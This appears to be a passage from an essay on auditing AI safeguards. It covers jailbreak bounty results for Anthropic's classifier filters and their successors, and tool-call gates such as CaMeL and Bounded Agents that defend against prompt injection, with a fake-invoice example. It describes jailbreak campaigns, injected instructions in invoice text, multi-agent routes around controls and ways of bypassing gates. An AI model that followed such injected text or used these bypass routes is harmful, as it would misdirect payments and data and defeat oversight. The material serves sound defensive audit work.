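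Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with a checklist drawn from an unrestricted model's answers, and an answer counted if it scored at least half that model's average. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on all ten questions.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-score mark. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports combined.

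Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, wrote on his blog that this target disappointed him because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose it because they think a novice would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon. In their simplified model of a 50-step process, the filters cut the novice's chance of finishing by a factor of about 100,000. They describe the model as illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent, although a real novice could ask again after a failed step.

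Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different claims. The bounty result is evidence that the system makes a full set of instructions much harder to obtain. It also shows that the system doesn't block every detailed answer to a forbidden question, since participants obtained dozens of answers that met the half-score mark.

The grading probably overstates how much dangerous help got through. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grader, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unrestricted model's.

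One report seemed at first to answer every question. The researchers found that the reply filter had correctly flagged the text, but a fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through. A test of the filter's scores would not have revealed the fault. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the filter raises a flag and whether that flag stops the reply.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Stopping attacks is much easier for a filter that can block nearly half of ordinary conversations. The bounty result is evidence about that strict prototype, so Anthropic needed new tests for a version that customers could tolerate.

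### What each layer contributed

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the company's current models. Claude could also refuse requests during the bounty, so when a participant failed, the cause might have been the model, the prompt filter or the reply filter.

To separate them, Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the bounty queries and measured the success rate under different configurations.

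| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training, no filters | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training, no filters | about 14% |
| The refusal-trained model and the prompt filter | 2% |
| The refusal-trained model and both filters | 0.5% |

On these queries, refusal training made little difference. The prompt filter stopped about six in seven of the attacks that the refusal-trained model would have answered, and the reply filter then stopped three-quarters of the rest.

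The reply filter's figure covers only attacks that had already passed the prompt filter, and the comparison has no run with the reply filter alone. With only the reply filter running, the attack success rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if it caught everything the prompt filter caught, to 12.5%, if it caught none of it. An auditor who wanted to rely on the reply filter during a prompt filter outage would need to know where in that range the rate falls.

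Sharma and colleagues think the starting rate was only 16% because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the filters, so that even an unrestricted model gave no harmful answer. The queries came from people attacking the complete prototype, and people attacking only one filter would probably have written different ones.

A second test used 10,000 machine-generated attacks on a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with smaller and less strict filters trained on the chemical weapons rules. Without filters, 86% of the attacks succeeded, so the model itself stopped 14%. With both filters, 4.4% succeeded. Even if the model again refused 14 of every 100 attacks, the filters stopped at least about 82. This is better evidence about the filters than the bounty, because the model stopped so few attacks by itself. The test doesn't show how much each filter contributed, because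 the 4.4% is a result for both together.

The researchers also checked whether the reply filter acted in time. They cut each blocked reply at the point where the filter would have stopped it, then used a language model to judge whether the remaining text was already harmful. The text was harmful in 117 of the 10,000 cases (1.17%). A test that counted every eventual block as a success would have missed all 117.

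The 4.4% figure is somewhat weaker evidence because of how the researchers set the thresholds. They chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms under set limits. If the reported attacks came from that same dataset, the figure makes the classifiers look slightly better than they are. An auditor should ask for results on attacks that nobody used for training or for setting the thresholds.

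### False alarms and cost

In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the less strict filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. Running the filters added 23.7% to computing costs.

An average over all traffic can hide a high block rate in one subject. Sharma and colleagues found that the filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. In a sample of real users' chemistry conversations, the filters blocked 3.4% that the model had not already refused. A company that sells a chemistry tutor would therefore need a chemistry-specific rate rather than the 0.38% average.

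### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants faced eight questions this time, and an automated grader told them whether they had passed each one. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort.

Four participants answered all eight questions, all in the last two days of the seven-day challenge. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same results and the same total payout of $55,000. HackerOne was Anthropic's partner in the challenge, so its account adds only limited independent support.

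The challenge proved that somebody could break the whole system, but it did not measure how long a criminal would take. Participants could use a grader to check whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and update the filters. That made the challenge less realistic but better as audit evidence, because all 3,700 hours of testing were on one version.

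The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. This error has little effect on the main result because Anthropic regraded the closest cases, but it is about half the size of the 0.5% success rate in the layer comparison. If a company reports very low miss rates, its labels need error rates at least as low.

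### What the 2026 successor changed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a structural weakness in using separate filters for prompts and replies, because a reply can look harmless by itself but be plainly harmful when read with the prompt. They therefore replaced both with an exchange filter, which reads the prompt first and then evaluates each part of the reply in the context of the whole conversation.

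The exchange filter used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair. To reduce this, the researchers split the work into two stages. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange, sending suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the guarded model produces internally while it writes. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no compute. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the system combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model.

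Cunningham and colleagues ran bounty tests on four systems. They counted a high-risk break when a single attack drew answers that earned at least half the possible score on at least six of eight questions.

| System | Queries from attackers | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused | Filter cost, first generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
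| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and broke it once, which took 30 of those hours. Nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1%.

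The reduction in compute is large and easy to check, but the security improvement is less certain because a rate based on one break can easily be luck. If the final version broke as often per query as the two-stage system without the probe, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 breaks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. At the first generation's rate, they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence because attackers learn as they go.

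The tests also used different models. The first-generation filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. As in the earlier bounty, people attacked the model and its filters together, so a model that refused more often could have lowered the break rate. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 had much effect, because the earlier work found that the filters mattered most. They also changed the payments and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

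A bounty does not include every attacker. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The two abstracts of *Constitutional Classifiers++* report figures for different systems, which are easy to confuse. The conference abstract reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a 0.036% refusal rate for the two-stage system without the probe. The full paper's abstract reports a 40-fold reduction and a 0.05% refusal rate for the final version. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original filters' 0.38%, but the drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt first generation in the table.

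### What an auditor needs for each filter

The accounts company's invoice filter is also a learned filter, and its auditor would need the same records as a chatbot's auditor. The table lists these records separately for a prompt filter and a reply filter, because one can change or fail while the other keeps working.

| Record | Prompt filter | Reply filter |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The filter's file, its training rules and the software that feeds it text | The same, plus the guarded model's version if the filter reads its internal numbers |
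| Threshold | The live setting and every change to it | The live setting, and how much text a user can receive before a stop takes effect |
| Labelled test set | Harmful and harmless prompts, with the source of each label | Stored harmful and harmless replies, each with its prompt |
| Misses | Share of harmful prompts that pass | Share of harmful replies that pass, plus those that the system stops too late |
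| False alarms | Share of harmless prompts blocked, by subject | Share of harmless replies cut off, by subject |
| Share of traffic screened | Prompts with a filter result, divided by all prompts that reached the model | Replies with a filter result, divided by all replies the model produced |
| Behaviour when down | Whether prompts wait, fail or pass unscreened | Whether replies stop or continue unscreened |

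An auditor cannot infer a filter's miss rate from the share of live traffic it blocks. Suppose the accounts company receives 100,000 documents a year, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter misses 10% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It flags about 590 documents, 90 of them correctly. If the filter broke and missed every malicious document, it would still flag about 500, and few managers would notice the difference on a chart. To measure misses, the auditor needs documents already labelled as malicious.

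Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 0.05% from a shadow deployment, in which new software processes live traffic while the old system still controls what users receive. They counted all flagged exchanges, including any real attacks, so the figure is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of traffic. It does not measure missed attacks or prove that the finished product would have stopped the flagged replies, which the auditor has to test with the blocking switched on.

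The share of traffic screened depends on which traffic is counted. Anthropic tells its customers that its filters run on every user request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that contractors' exchanges went without the biological weapons filters for 11 months. Both can be true, because contractors are not ordinary users. An auditor who counted only customer traffic would report full coverage and miss the gap. Traffic that bypasses the filters may not appear in their logs, so the total has to come from the servers that run the model.

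For the last row of the table, the auditor can stop the filter on a test copy and send a harmless prompt. If the model answers normally, the product runs unfiltered during filter outages, and the auditor needs the dates and lengths of all such outages in the audit period. A company may have good reasons to accept unfiltered operation for an invoice filter backed by a strict payment gate, but it would be harder to justify for a weapons filter backed only by the model's refusals.

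The auditor should also check what the user receives after a filter flags a request. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. The user may still receive an answer. The log would record that the filter worked, but whether the answer is harmful depends on Opus 5 and any filters around it.

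### A filter's decisions are observed behaviour too

A fair objection is that the filters replace one trained model with another. Like a refusal, a learned filter's decision follows no rule that an auditor can read, and rewording an attack can change it. An auditor can read the constitution, but it records what Anthropic wanted the filters to learn, which may differ from what they learned.

A filter is still easier to test than a refusal. The company can freeze a version of the filter and keep using it while the main model changes. The auditor can also test the control directly by sending the filter a prompt or a stored reply and comparing its score with the threshold.

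Cunningham and colleagues ran a test of this kind on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, none of whose attacks had been used to train the filters. Their best probe, set to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. No new refusal could affect the result because the replies already existed. The share of harmful replies that the probe missed is higher than 1.4% if the 7,000 include attempts that the model had already refused. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point, which they note may make the attack success rate look too low.

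A probe is less separable from the model it guards than an ordinary filter is, because it reads that model's internal activations. A test on Sonnet 4.5 is therefore weak evidence about a probe on the next model. The company would have to train and test a new probe.

Either kind of filter still provides only statistical evidence. An auditor can read the payment gate's account check and work out how it will handle an account number that nobody has tested. For a learned filter, the auditor has only a miss rate on a particular set of attacks. As with a refusal test, a clean result is limited evidence, and attacks adapted to the filter may succeed more often than those tested.

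### Two filters that miss the same attacks

Suppose a prompt filter and a reply filter each miss 10% of attacks. Only 1% of attacks will pass both if the reply filter also misses 10% of the attacks that the prompt filter missed. A company that multiplies the two rates to report a 1% combined miss rate is assuming this.

Out of 1,000 attacks, the prompt filter misses 100. If the two filters fail independently, the reply filter misses 10 of those 100. If the same attacks tend to fool both, it misses more. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a general formula for an AI system and an AI auditor that checks it, and it applies equally to two filters. For miss rates a and b with correlation r:

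both miss = ab + r√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent filters. The second is the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. With a and b both at 0.1, each standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. At a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.055, so 5.5% of attacks get past both filters, more than five times what the company reported. At a correlation of 1, 10% get past both, and the second filter adds nothing.

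In a system like Anthropic's first generation, the two filters' failures are probably somewhat correlated. Sharma and colleagues trained both filters on examples based on the same written rules and started from the same family of models. If the rules omit a dangerous subject, neither filter has learned to block it. Even developing the filters separately would not guarantee that they fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

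Adding more filters of the same kind may not help much. In one simple model, some attacks beat every such filter for a shared reason, and the filters miss the remaining attacks independently. This model matches the 10% and 5.5% miss rates above if about 5.3% of attacks beat every filter. A third filter would then lower the joint miss rate from 5.5% to about 5.3%, and further filters would barely change it. If all misses were independent, three filters would together let through 0.1% of attacks.

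Cunningham and colleagues looked for filters that make different mistakes. On attack data, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate language-model filter than two language-model filters' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a language-model filter also worked better than combining two language-model filters. An auditor cannot use this correlation in the formula, because it measures how similarly two filters rank all the attacks, not whether they miss the same ones.

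The formula also applies only when either filter alone can block an attack. In the successor, the second stage receives only what the first stage escalates, so an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently missed 10% of attacks, the system would miss 19%. The designers limit these misses by setting a low threshold for escalation in the first stage. In the shadow deployment, that stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 100 times the share that the whole system flagged.

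The auditor can measure the joint miss rate of two separate filters instead of assuming a correlation. Each labelled attack needs a prompt and a stored harmful reply. The auditor runs the prompt filter on every prompt and the reply filter on every reply, including replies to prompts that the prompt filter would have blocked, then counts the attacks that both filters missed.

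## Tool-call gates: evidence that holds when the model is compromised

The accounts assistant's payment gate compares two account numbers. The result is the same whether the model works correctly, makes a mistake or follows a thief's instructions, so evidence about the gate stays valid when the model is compromised. This holds only if the model cannot edit the rules or the supplier file and has no other way to reach the bank.

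Engineers who design tool-call gates treat the model as untrusted. They assume it may propose any action, and they use separate software to decide which proposals run. The assumption is realistic. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models followed injected instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

The simplest gate checks each proposed action by itself. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, also limits what an attacker's text can make the assistant do. Muruaga's design accounts for the assistant's earlier actions in the same session.

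### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Suppose the accounts company rebuilt its assistant this way, and a clerk typed "Pay this month's Harlow invoice". The assistant would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
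2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. To extract the details, it passes the invoice to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return values in the required format.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from a labelled value inherits the label, so the account number carries a label showing that it came from the invoice.
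4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

The white text in the fake Harlow invoice contains instructions to send an email and make a payment, and different parts of CaMeL stop them. No email goes out because the program has no step for sending one, and the quarantined model cannot add a step. The payment is harder to stop because the clerk did request one. The quarantined model may return the attacker's account number, which the program would pay. A policy that accepts only account numbers from the supplier file would deny the call or require the clerk's approval.

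In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that CaMeL builds on a design he proposed in 2023. His design separated the two models but had no labels or policies, so an attacker could still change the address the assistant sent a document to.

An attacker keeps some influence even when the plan is fixed, because untrusted data can still decide which branch of the program runs (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). If the planning model wrote "pay today if the invoice is overdue, otherwise schedule it", the attacker could get paid sooner by writing "overdue" on the invoice.

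### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

CaMeL's developers say that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks with built-in attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also says it stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests by other researchers agree about the security but find greater drawbacks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that several assistants shared each job, then ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every assistant used it. Most of the evidence comes from two older models. The success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1, and from 24.6% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 with or without CaMeL, so its results don't show whether CaMeL works. In a separate comparison on small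 models, *CapLite* (2026) reports 20 successful attacks on CaMeL in 13,935 runs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The rate fell partly because the planning model has to write its program before it receives any data, so it has to predict what each tool's output will look like. In the comparison in *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks. *CapLite* reports that CaMeL also uses more tokens, 93,700 per run compared with 28,000 for an assistant with no defence.

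Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies, because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. Their figures therefore cover only the fixed plan, which would not have prevented the Harlow payment. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the policies on halves CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. An auditor should check that a company's security and task-completion figures come from the same configuration, since the configuration without policies completes more of these tasks but lacks the protection that a payment system most needs.

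CaMeL's guarantee also covers only what its labels track. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, because CaMeL updates labels only on the steps that run. They also found that the ordinary code around the interpreter retries failed programs without tracking what each failure reveals. CaMeL has no mathematical proof of soundness to rule out further gaps like these.

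### Bounded Agents: scope, combinations and intent

*Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026 by Muruaga, an independent researcher, describes a design in which every tool call passes through a gateway. The gateway keeps a signed record of what the session may do and a history of what it has done. It allows an action only if the action passes six checks, the most important of which concern scope, combinations of actions and intent.

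A scope lists the permitted resources (R), action types (A) and classes of data (D), along with the prohibited combinations of actions (X). When one assistant hands part of a job to another, the gateway combines the first assistant's scope with the limits of the second one's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second assistant gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and the prohibitions in both apply to it. Whatever the first assistant has used of the session's budget, for example on irreversible actions, also counts against the second. An attacker who takes over the second assistant therefore can't reach more than the first one could.

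Combination rules cover actions that are harmless separately but risky together. The accounts assistant may need to read supplier balances and email outsiders, but doing both in one session could leak the balances. If the rules forbid that pair, the gateway denies whichever action comes second. The rules can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a confidential document, copying it into a new file and sending that file to a colleague.

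Muruaga proves that these rules work if they cover every outcome the company wants to prevent, the gateway handles requests one at a time, and the rules stay fixed during the session. For example, if every leak requires both a confidential read and an outside email, the first action is already in the session's history when the assistant attempts the second, so the gateway denies the second and prevents the leak.

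The proof applies only to rules that are still in force. If the declared task explicitly authorises both actions in a forbidden pair, the gateway lifts the rule against that pair for the session, but it never lifts a rule about a longer sequence. An auditor therefore needs the list of lifted rules as well as the rule file.

The person or system starting a session first declares a description of the task, and the intent check compares each action with that description. For the Harlow job, the description might allow reading invoices and making payments but not changing a password. A company can set the check to deny violations or to allow and record them. The second setting has the same weakness as the company's payment rule in "record only" mode.

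The remaining checks cover the actor's identity, the task and policy version to which the request belongs, and approvals for high-impact actions. Each approval is valid once, for one exact action. The gateway also checks that it can write its record, and denies the action if it cannot.

### Inserting the attack by hand

Muruaga's main test assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. It used 609 task-injection pairs from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. After the assistant's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly, so the test didn't depend on whether the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, would have fallen for the attack. Muruaga ran each pair with and without the gateway.

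For two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), Muruaga ran no model and instead checked whether the rules would block the attacker's tool given the earlier actions. The attack success rate without the gateway is therefore 100% by construction. Muruaga repeated both checks with an incomplete set of combination rules.

| Benchmark | Attack | Success without gateway | Success with full rules | Success with incomplete rules |
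|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% | Not reported |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% | Not reported |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% | Not reported |
| InjecAgent | Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| ASB | Disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
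| ASB | Stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |

The AgentDojo test is good evidence about the gateway because the forbidden calls did not depend on the model's judgement. But the 609 pairs are not independent tests. Muruaga sorts them into 12 groups by setting and type of attack. In one group, the attacker tries to remove a user from a Slack workspace. That attack failed every time even without the gateway, so the 0% for that group is not evidence about the gateway.

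Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the gateway. In 14, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task. For example, the gateway could not distinguish a calendar event the attacker wanted from one the user wanted. The other four deleted files, because no rule forbade reading a file and then deleting one.

On InjecAgent, the rise from 0% to 39.9% came from removing a single pair from the rules. On ASB, two of the attacker's tools, DataExfiltrationTool and DataExportTool, got through because the test's classifier mislabelled them as tools that write data. An existing rule would have blocked both if they had been labelled as tools that send data outside. Reading the combination rules would not reveal this error, so the auditor also has to read the table that assigns each tool to an action type.

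The gateway made the assistant less useful. In 949 task-injection pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

Muruaga wrote both the rules and the tests and corrected software faults and unworkable policies before the final runs. This is normal engineering, but a company's first attempt at writing rules for its own tools would probably do worse. The inserted attacks also did not adapt to the gateway's refusals or spread over many turns, and all the benchmarks are synthetic.

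Muruaga deliberately leaves several harms unaddressed. The gateway does not check the details of each tool call, such as who receives a payment. It also does not check whether a permitted action is wise, which is why 60.4% of direct-harm cases succeed on InjecAgent. It keeps a separate history for each session, so an attacker can read the balances in one session and email them in the next. The design also assumes nobody has broken into the gateway itself.

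The fake Harlow invoice falls into the first of these gaps. The accounts assistant has to read invoices and make payments to do its job, so both actions are in scope and match the declared task. Only the account number is wrong, so the company would still need its account check if it adopted this design.

### AEGIS: a firewall that scans for known attacks

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for tool calls. It extracts all the text from each proposed call, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and applies the company's own policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

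AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' test and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. Those six were ordinary database queries whose use of "OR" resembled a common attack. The developers assembled the 48 attacks from known techniques, and even a random sample of that size could not rule out a miss rate as high as about 6%. The paper acknowledges that AEGIS may miss new variants.

The breakdown of the 48 attacks used to test AEGIS also shows why an auditor should count the tests for each rule. AEGIS has a pattern for leaks of personal information, but none of the attacks is listed under it. Another pattern flags transfers of more than 5 kilobytes to outside addresses. A list of supplier balances could easily be smaller than that, and the reported total of 48 out of 48 does not show what happens just below the threshold.

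### Routes around the gate

A gate's test results are worth little if the assistant can reach the bank without going through the gate. AEGIS modifies the software libraries an assistant uses to communicate with its model, and Yuan and colleagues state that it does not cover calls made outside those libraries. An attacker who can run a small program on the assistant's server might be able to call the bank directly, and AEGIS would have no record of the call.

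*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) avoids this by letting only one component, the executor, call outside services. The assistant submits a proposal, and a policy engine ties its approval to the exact request with a cryptographic code. The executor recalculates the code before acting. If the assistant changes the recipient after approval, the codes no longer match and the executor refuses. Ma and Schmid point out that checking a call's details cannot replace this arrangement, because some tools have no details to check. For example, a tool called "pay all invoices due today" might take no inputs.

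To test for routes around the gate, the auditor can start with the bank's list of credentials and find out which programs hold each one. If the assistant's own process holds a working credential, the assistant can bypass the gate. The auditor then runs a program in the assistant's environment, with the assistant's permissions, and tries to make a small payment without going through the gate. The bank should reject it. The auditor should also try the assistant's general-purpose tools, since the assistant could use a web browser to log in to the bank's website.

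These attempts cover only the routes the auditor thinks of. Tracing every transfer on the bank's statement back to an entry in the gate's log can reveal a route nobody considered, but only after someone has used it.

When assistants work together, an attacker can use one to get around another's controls. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating assistant used one assistant to search a database and another to send messages. Each ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator did not act on the instruction but included it in its request to the messaging assistant. The messaging assistant treated that text as a trusted request from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

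An auditor who tested each assistant separately would have passed all three. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system is vulnerable if it has more than one assistant and a tool that returns untrusted data. They fix this by sending instructions and data between assistants through separate channels, with software that keeps data out of the instruction channel. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the five models, but the completion rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

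### One direct test for each rule and boundary

To test the gate itself, the auditor needs the rules as they run on the live system and the files and settings they depend on. For the accounts assistant, these are the rule file, the supplier file, the list of tools with their action types, and the switch that sets each rule to block or only to record. The auditor then writes at least one direct control test for each rule and states the expected result before running it. If a rule contains a number, the auditor tests that number and a value just past it.

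Suppose the company has added a few of Muruaga's rules to its own. A basic set of tests might look like this:

| Rule | Request that should pass | Requests that the gate should stop |
|---|---|---|
| The account must match the supplier file | A payment to Harlow's account | A payment to an unknown account, or to another supplier's account under Harlow's name |
| Hold a payment if the day's total to one supplier would exceed $10,000 | A payment that brings the total to exactly $10,000 | One more cent; the second of two $6,000 payments submitted at the same moment |
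| One approval covers one exact payment | The approved payment, unchanged | The same approval used twice, after it expires, or with a different amount |
| No outside email after reading all supplier balances | An email to Harlow in a new session | The same email after reading the balances, or after copying them to a file |
| No payment without a log entry | A payment while the log is running | The same payment while the log is stopped |

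The table includes the two simultaneous payments because Muruaga's proof assumes that the gateway handles requests one at a time. If the gate checks both payments before recording either, each appears to be within the limit and both go through. Tests that send one request at a time would miss this fault.

A passing test can also reveal a fault in the design. If the auditor sends Harlow $10,000 just before midnight and another $10,000 just after, the gate should allow both because the rule counts by day. The gate worked correctly, but the company still has to decide whether the rule is strict enough.

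Muruaga tested the gateway with a similar list of 43 requests and sequences, of which 19 were legitimate and 24 were attacks. The attacks included reused approvals, an expired approval and a third transfer when the budget allowed two. The gateway admitted all the legitimate cases and blocked 23 of the attacks. The attack that succeeded split the reading and the sending between two sessions, a stated limit of the design. Muruaga wrote all 43 cases, so an auditor at another company would want to add some that the gateway's designer had not considered.

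### Testing once and checking for changes

Under the PCAOB's approach to automated controls, the auditor could test the payment gate once and then rely on the company's controls over changes. A program without randomness gives the same output whenever its inputs and settings are the same. If the gate blocked an unknown account in March, it will block that account in October as long as neither the gate nor the supplier file has changed.

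After the March test, the auditor's main task is to find out what changed. The company should keep each version of the rules and settings, the reason for each change, the names of the people who proposed and approved it, and the results of the tests that followed. The auditor should start with the changes the live system recorded and look for the approval of each one, because starting with the approvals would miss any change an engineer made without approval.

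The auditor needs a record of the rules that covers the whole audit period, such as a change log that engineers cannot edit or an hourly hash (a short code derived from a file's contents) of the settings file. Comparing the rules only at the start and end of the year can miss changes made in between. If an engineer switched the payment rule to "record only" in June and switched it back nineteen days later, hashes of the settings file taken in March and December would still match.

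Even with good change records, one test may not be enough for every part of a gate. The supplier file changes in normal use, often several times a week. If a thief persuades a clerk to replace Harlow's account number in that file, the gate will approve the thief's payments without any change to its rules. The auditor therefore has to run a separate test of the process for changing suppliers' bank details.

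New tools can also leave an old test incomplete. If the company connects the assistant to a second bank, the March test doesn't cover payments through that bank. A gate that denies every tool missing from its list is safer when tools are added than one that allows unlisted tools, and the auditor can check which kind it is by submitting a call to an invented tool.

Other rules depend on the clock or on a record of past actions. Ma and Schmid assume that the clocks in their system roughly agree and that its record of used approvals survives a crash. If a restart erases that record, a used approval may work again. The auditor should test this by restarting the gate and resubmitting a used approval.

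The practice does not suit a gate that uses a model to judge whether a payment looks suspicious, because that gate is a learned filter. It partly suits CaMeL, whose interpreter and policies are ordinary code. But CaMeL's planning model writes a new program for each request, so testing one program doesn't show that the next will be sensible.

### Harm within the rules

A gate can enforce only the rules that someone has written. Muruaga suggests measuring coverage by listing the outcomes a company wants to prevent and calculating the share that the combination rules cover. The rules for AgentDojo's office tasks scored 100%, but the score doesn't account for outcomes missing from the list. An auditor can compile a separate list from past incidents and published attacks, then check the rules against it.

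A gate that examines one call at a time can forbid an action but cannot require one to happen later. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that must resolve or escalate every incident before finishing. The paper's extension to CaMeL translates the planning model's program into a simplified representation of every path it could take, then checks each path against the rules before anything runs. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

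Permitted actions can still do damage. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing mail, where an injected prompt can cause the system to send sensitive data in a plausible email. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every action their policies allow is what the user wanted. The accounts assistant may be able to pay a genuine supplier twice for the same delivery without breaking any rule in the table above.

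Companies often send such uncertain cases to a person, and the control then depends on how carefully that person reviews them. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this problem, and Willison describes it as the risk that people who constantly receive approval requests start approving everything. Muruaga aims for an approval burden below 15% when calibrating which actions need approval. If that means 15% of actions and the accounts assistant takes 2,000 actions a week, the clerk could still face up to 300 requests a week.

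The auditor can easily test the approval software, including whether it holds a payment until it is approved and whether an approval works only once. To test the clerk, the auditor can plant payments with wrong account numbers among the real requests and count how many she approves. Software should cancel the planted payments before any money moves. If she approves 6 of 60, she misses about one bad payment in ten under those conditions. The auditor should spread the planted payments over the whole period, including busy days, because the clerk's attention on a quiet day is weak evidence of her attention at the end of the financial year.

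## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: evidence for controls on what leaves the system

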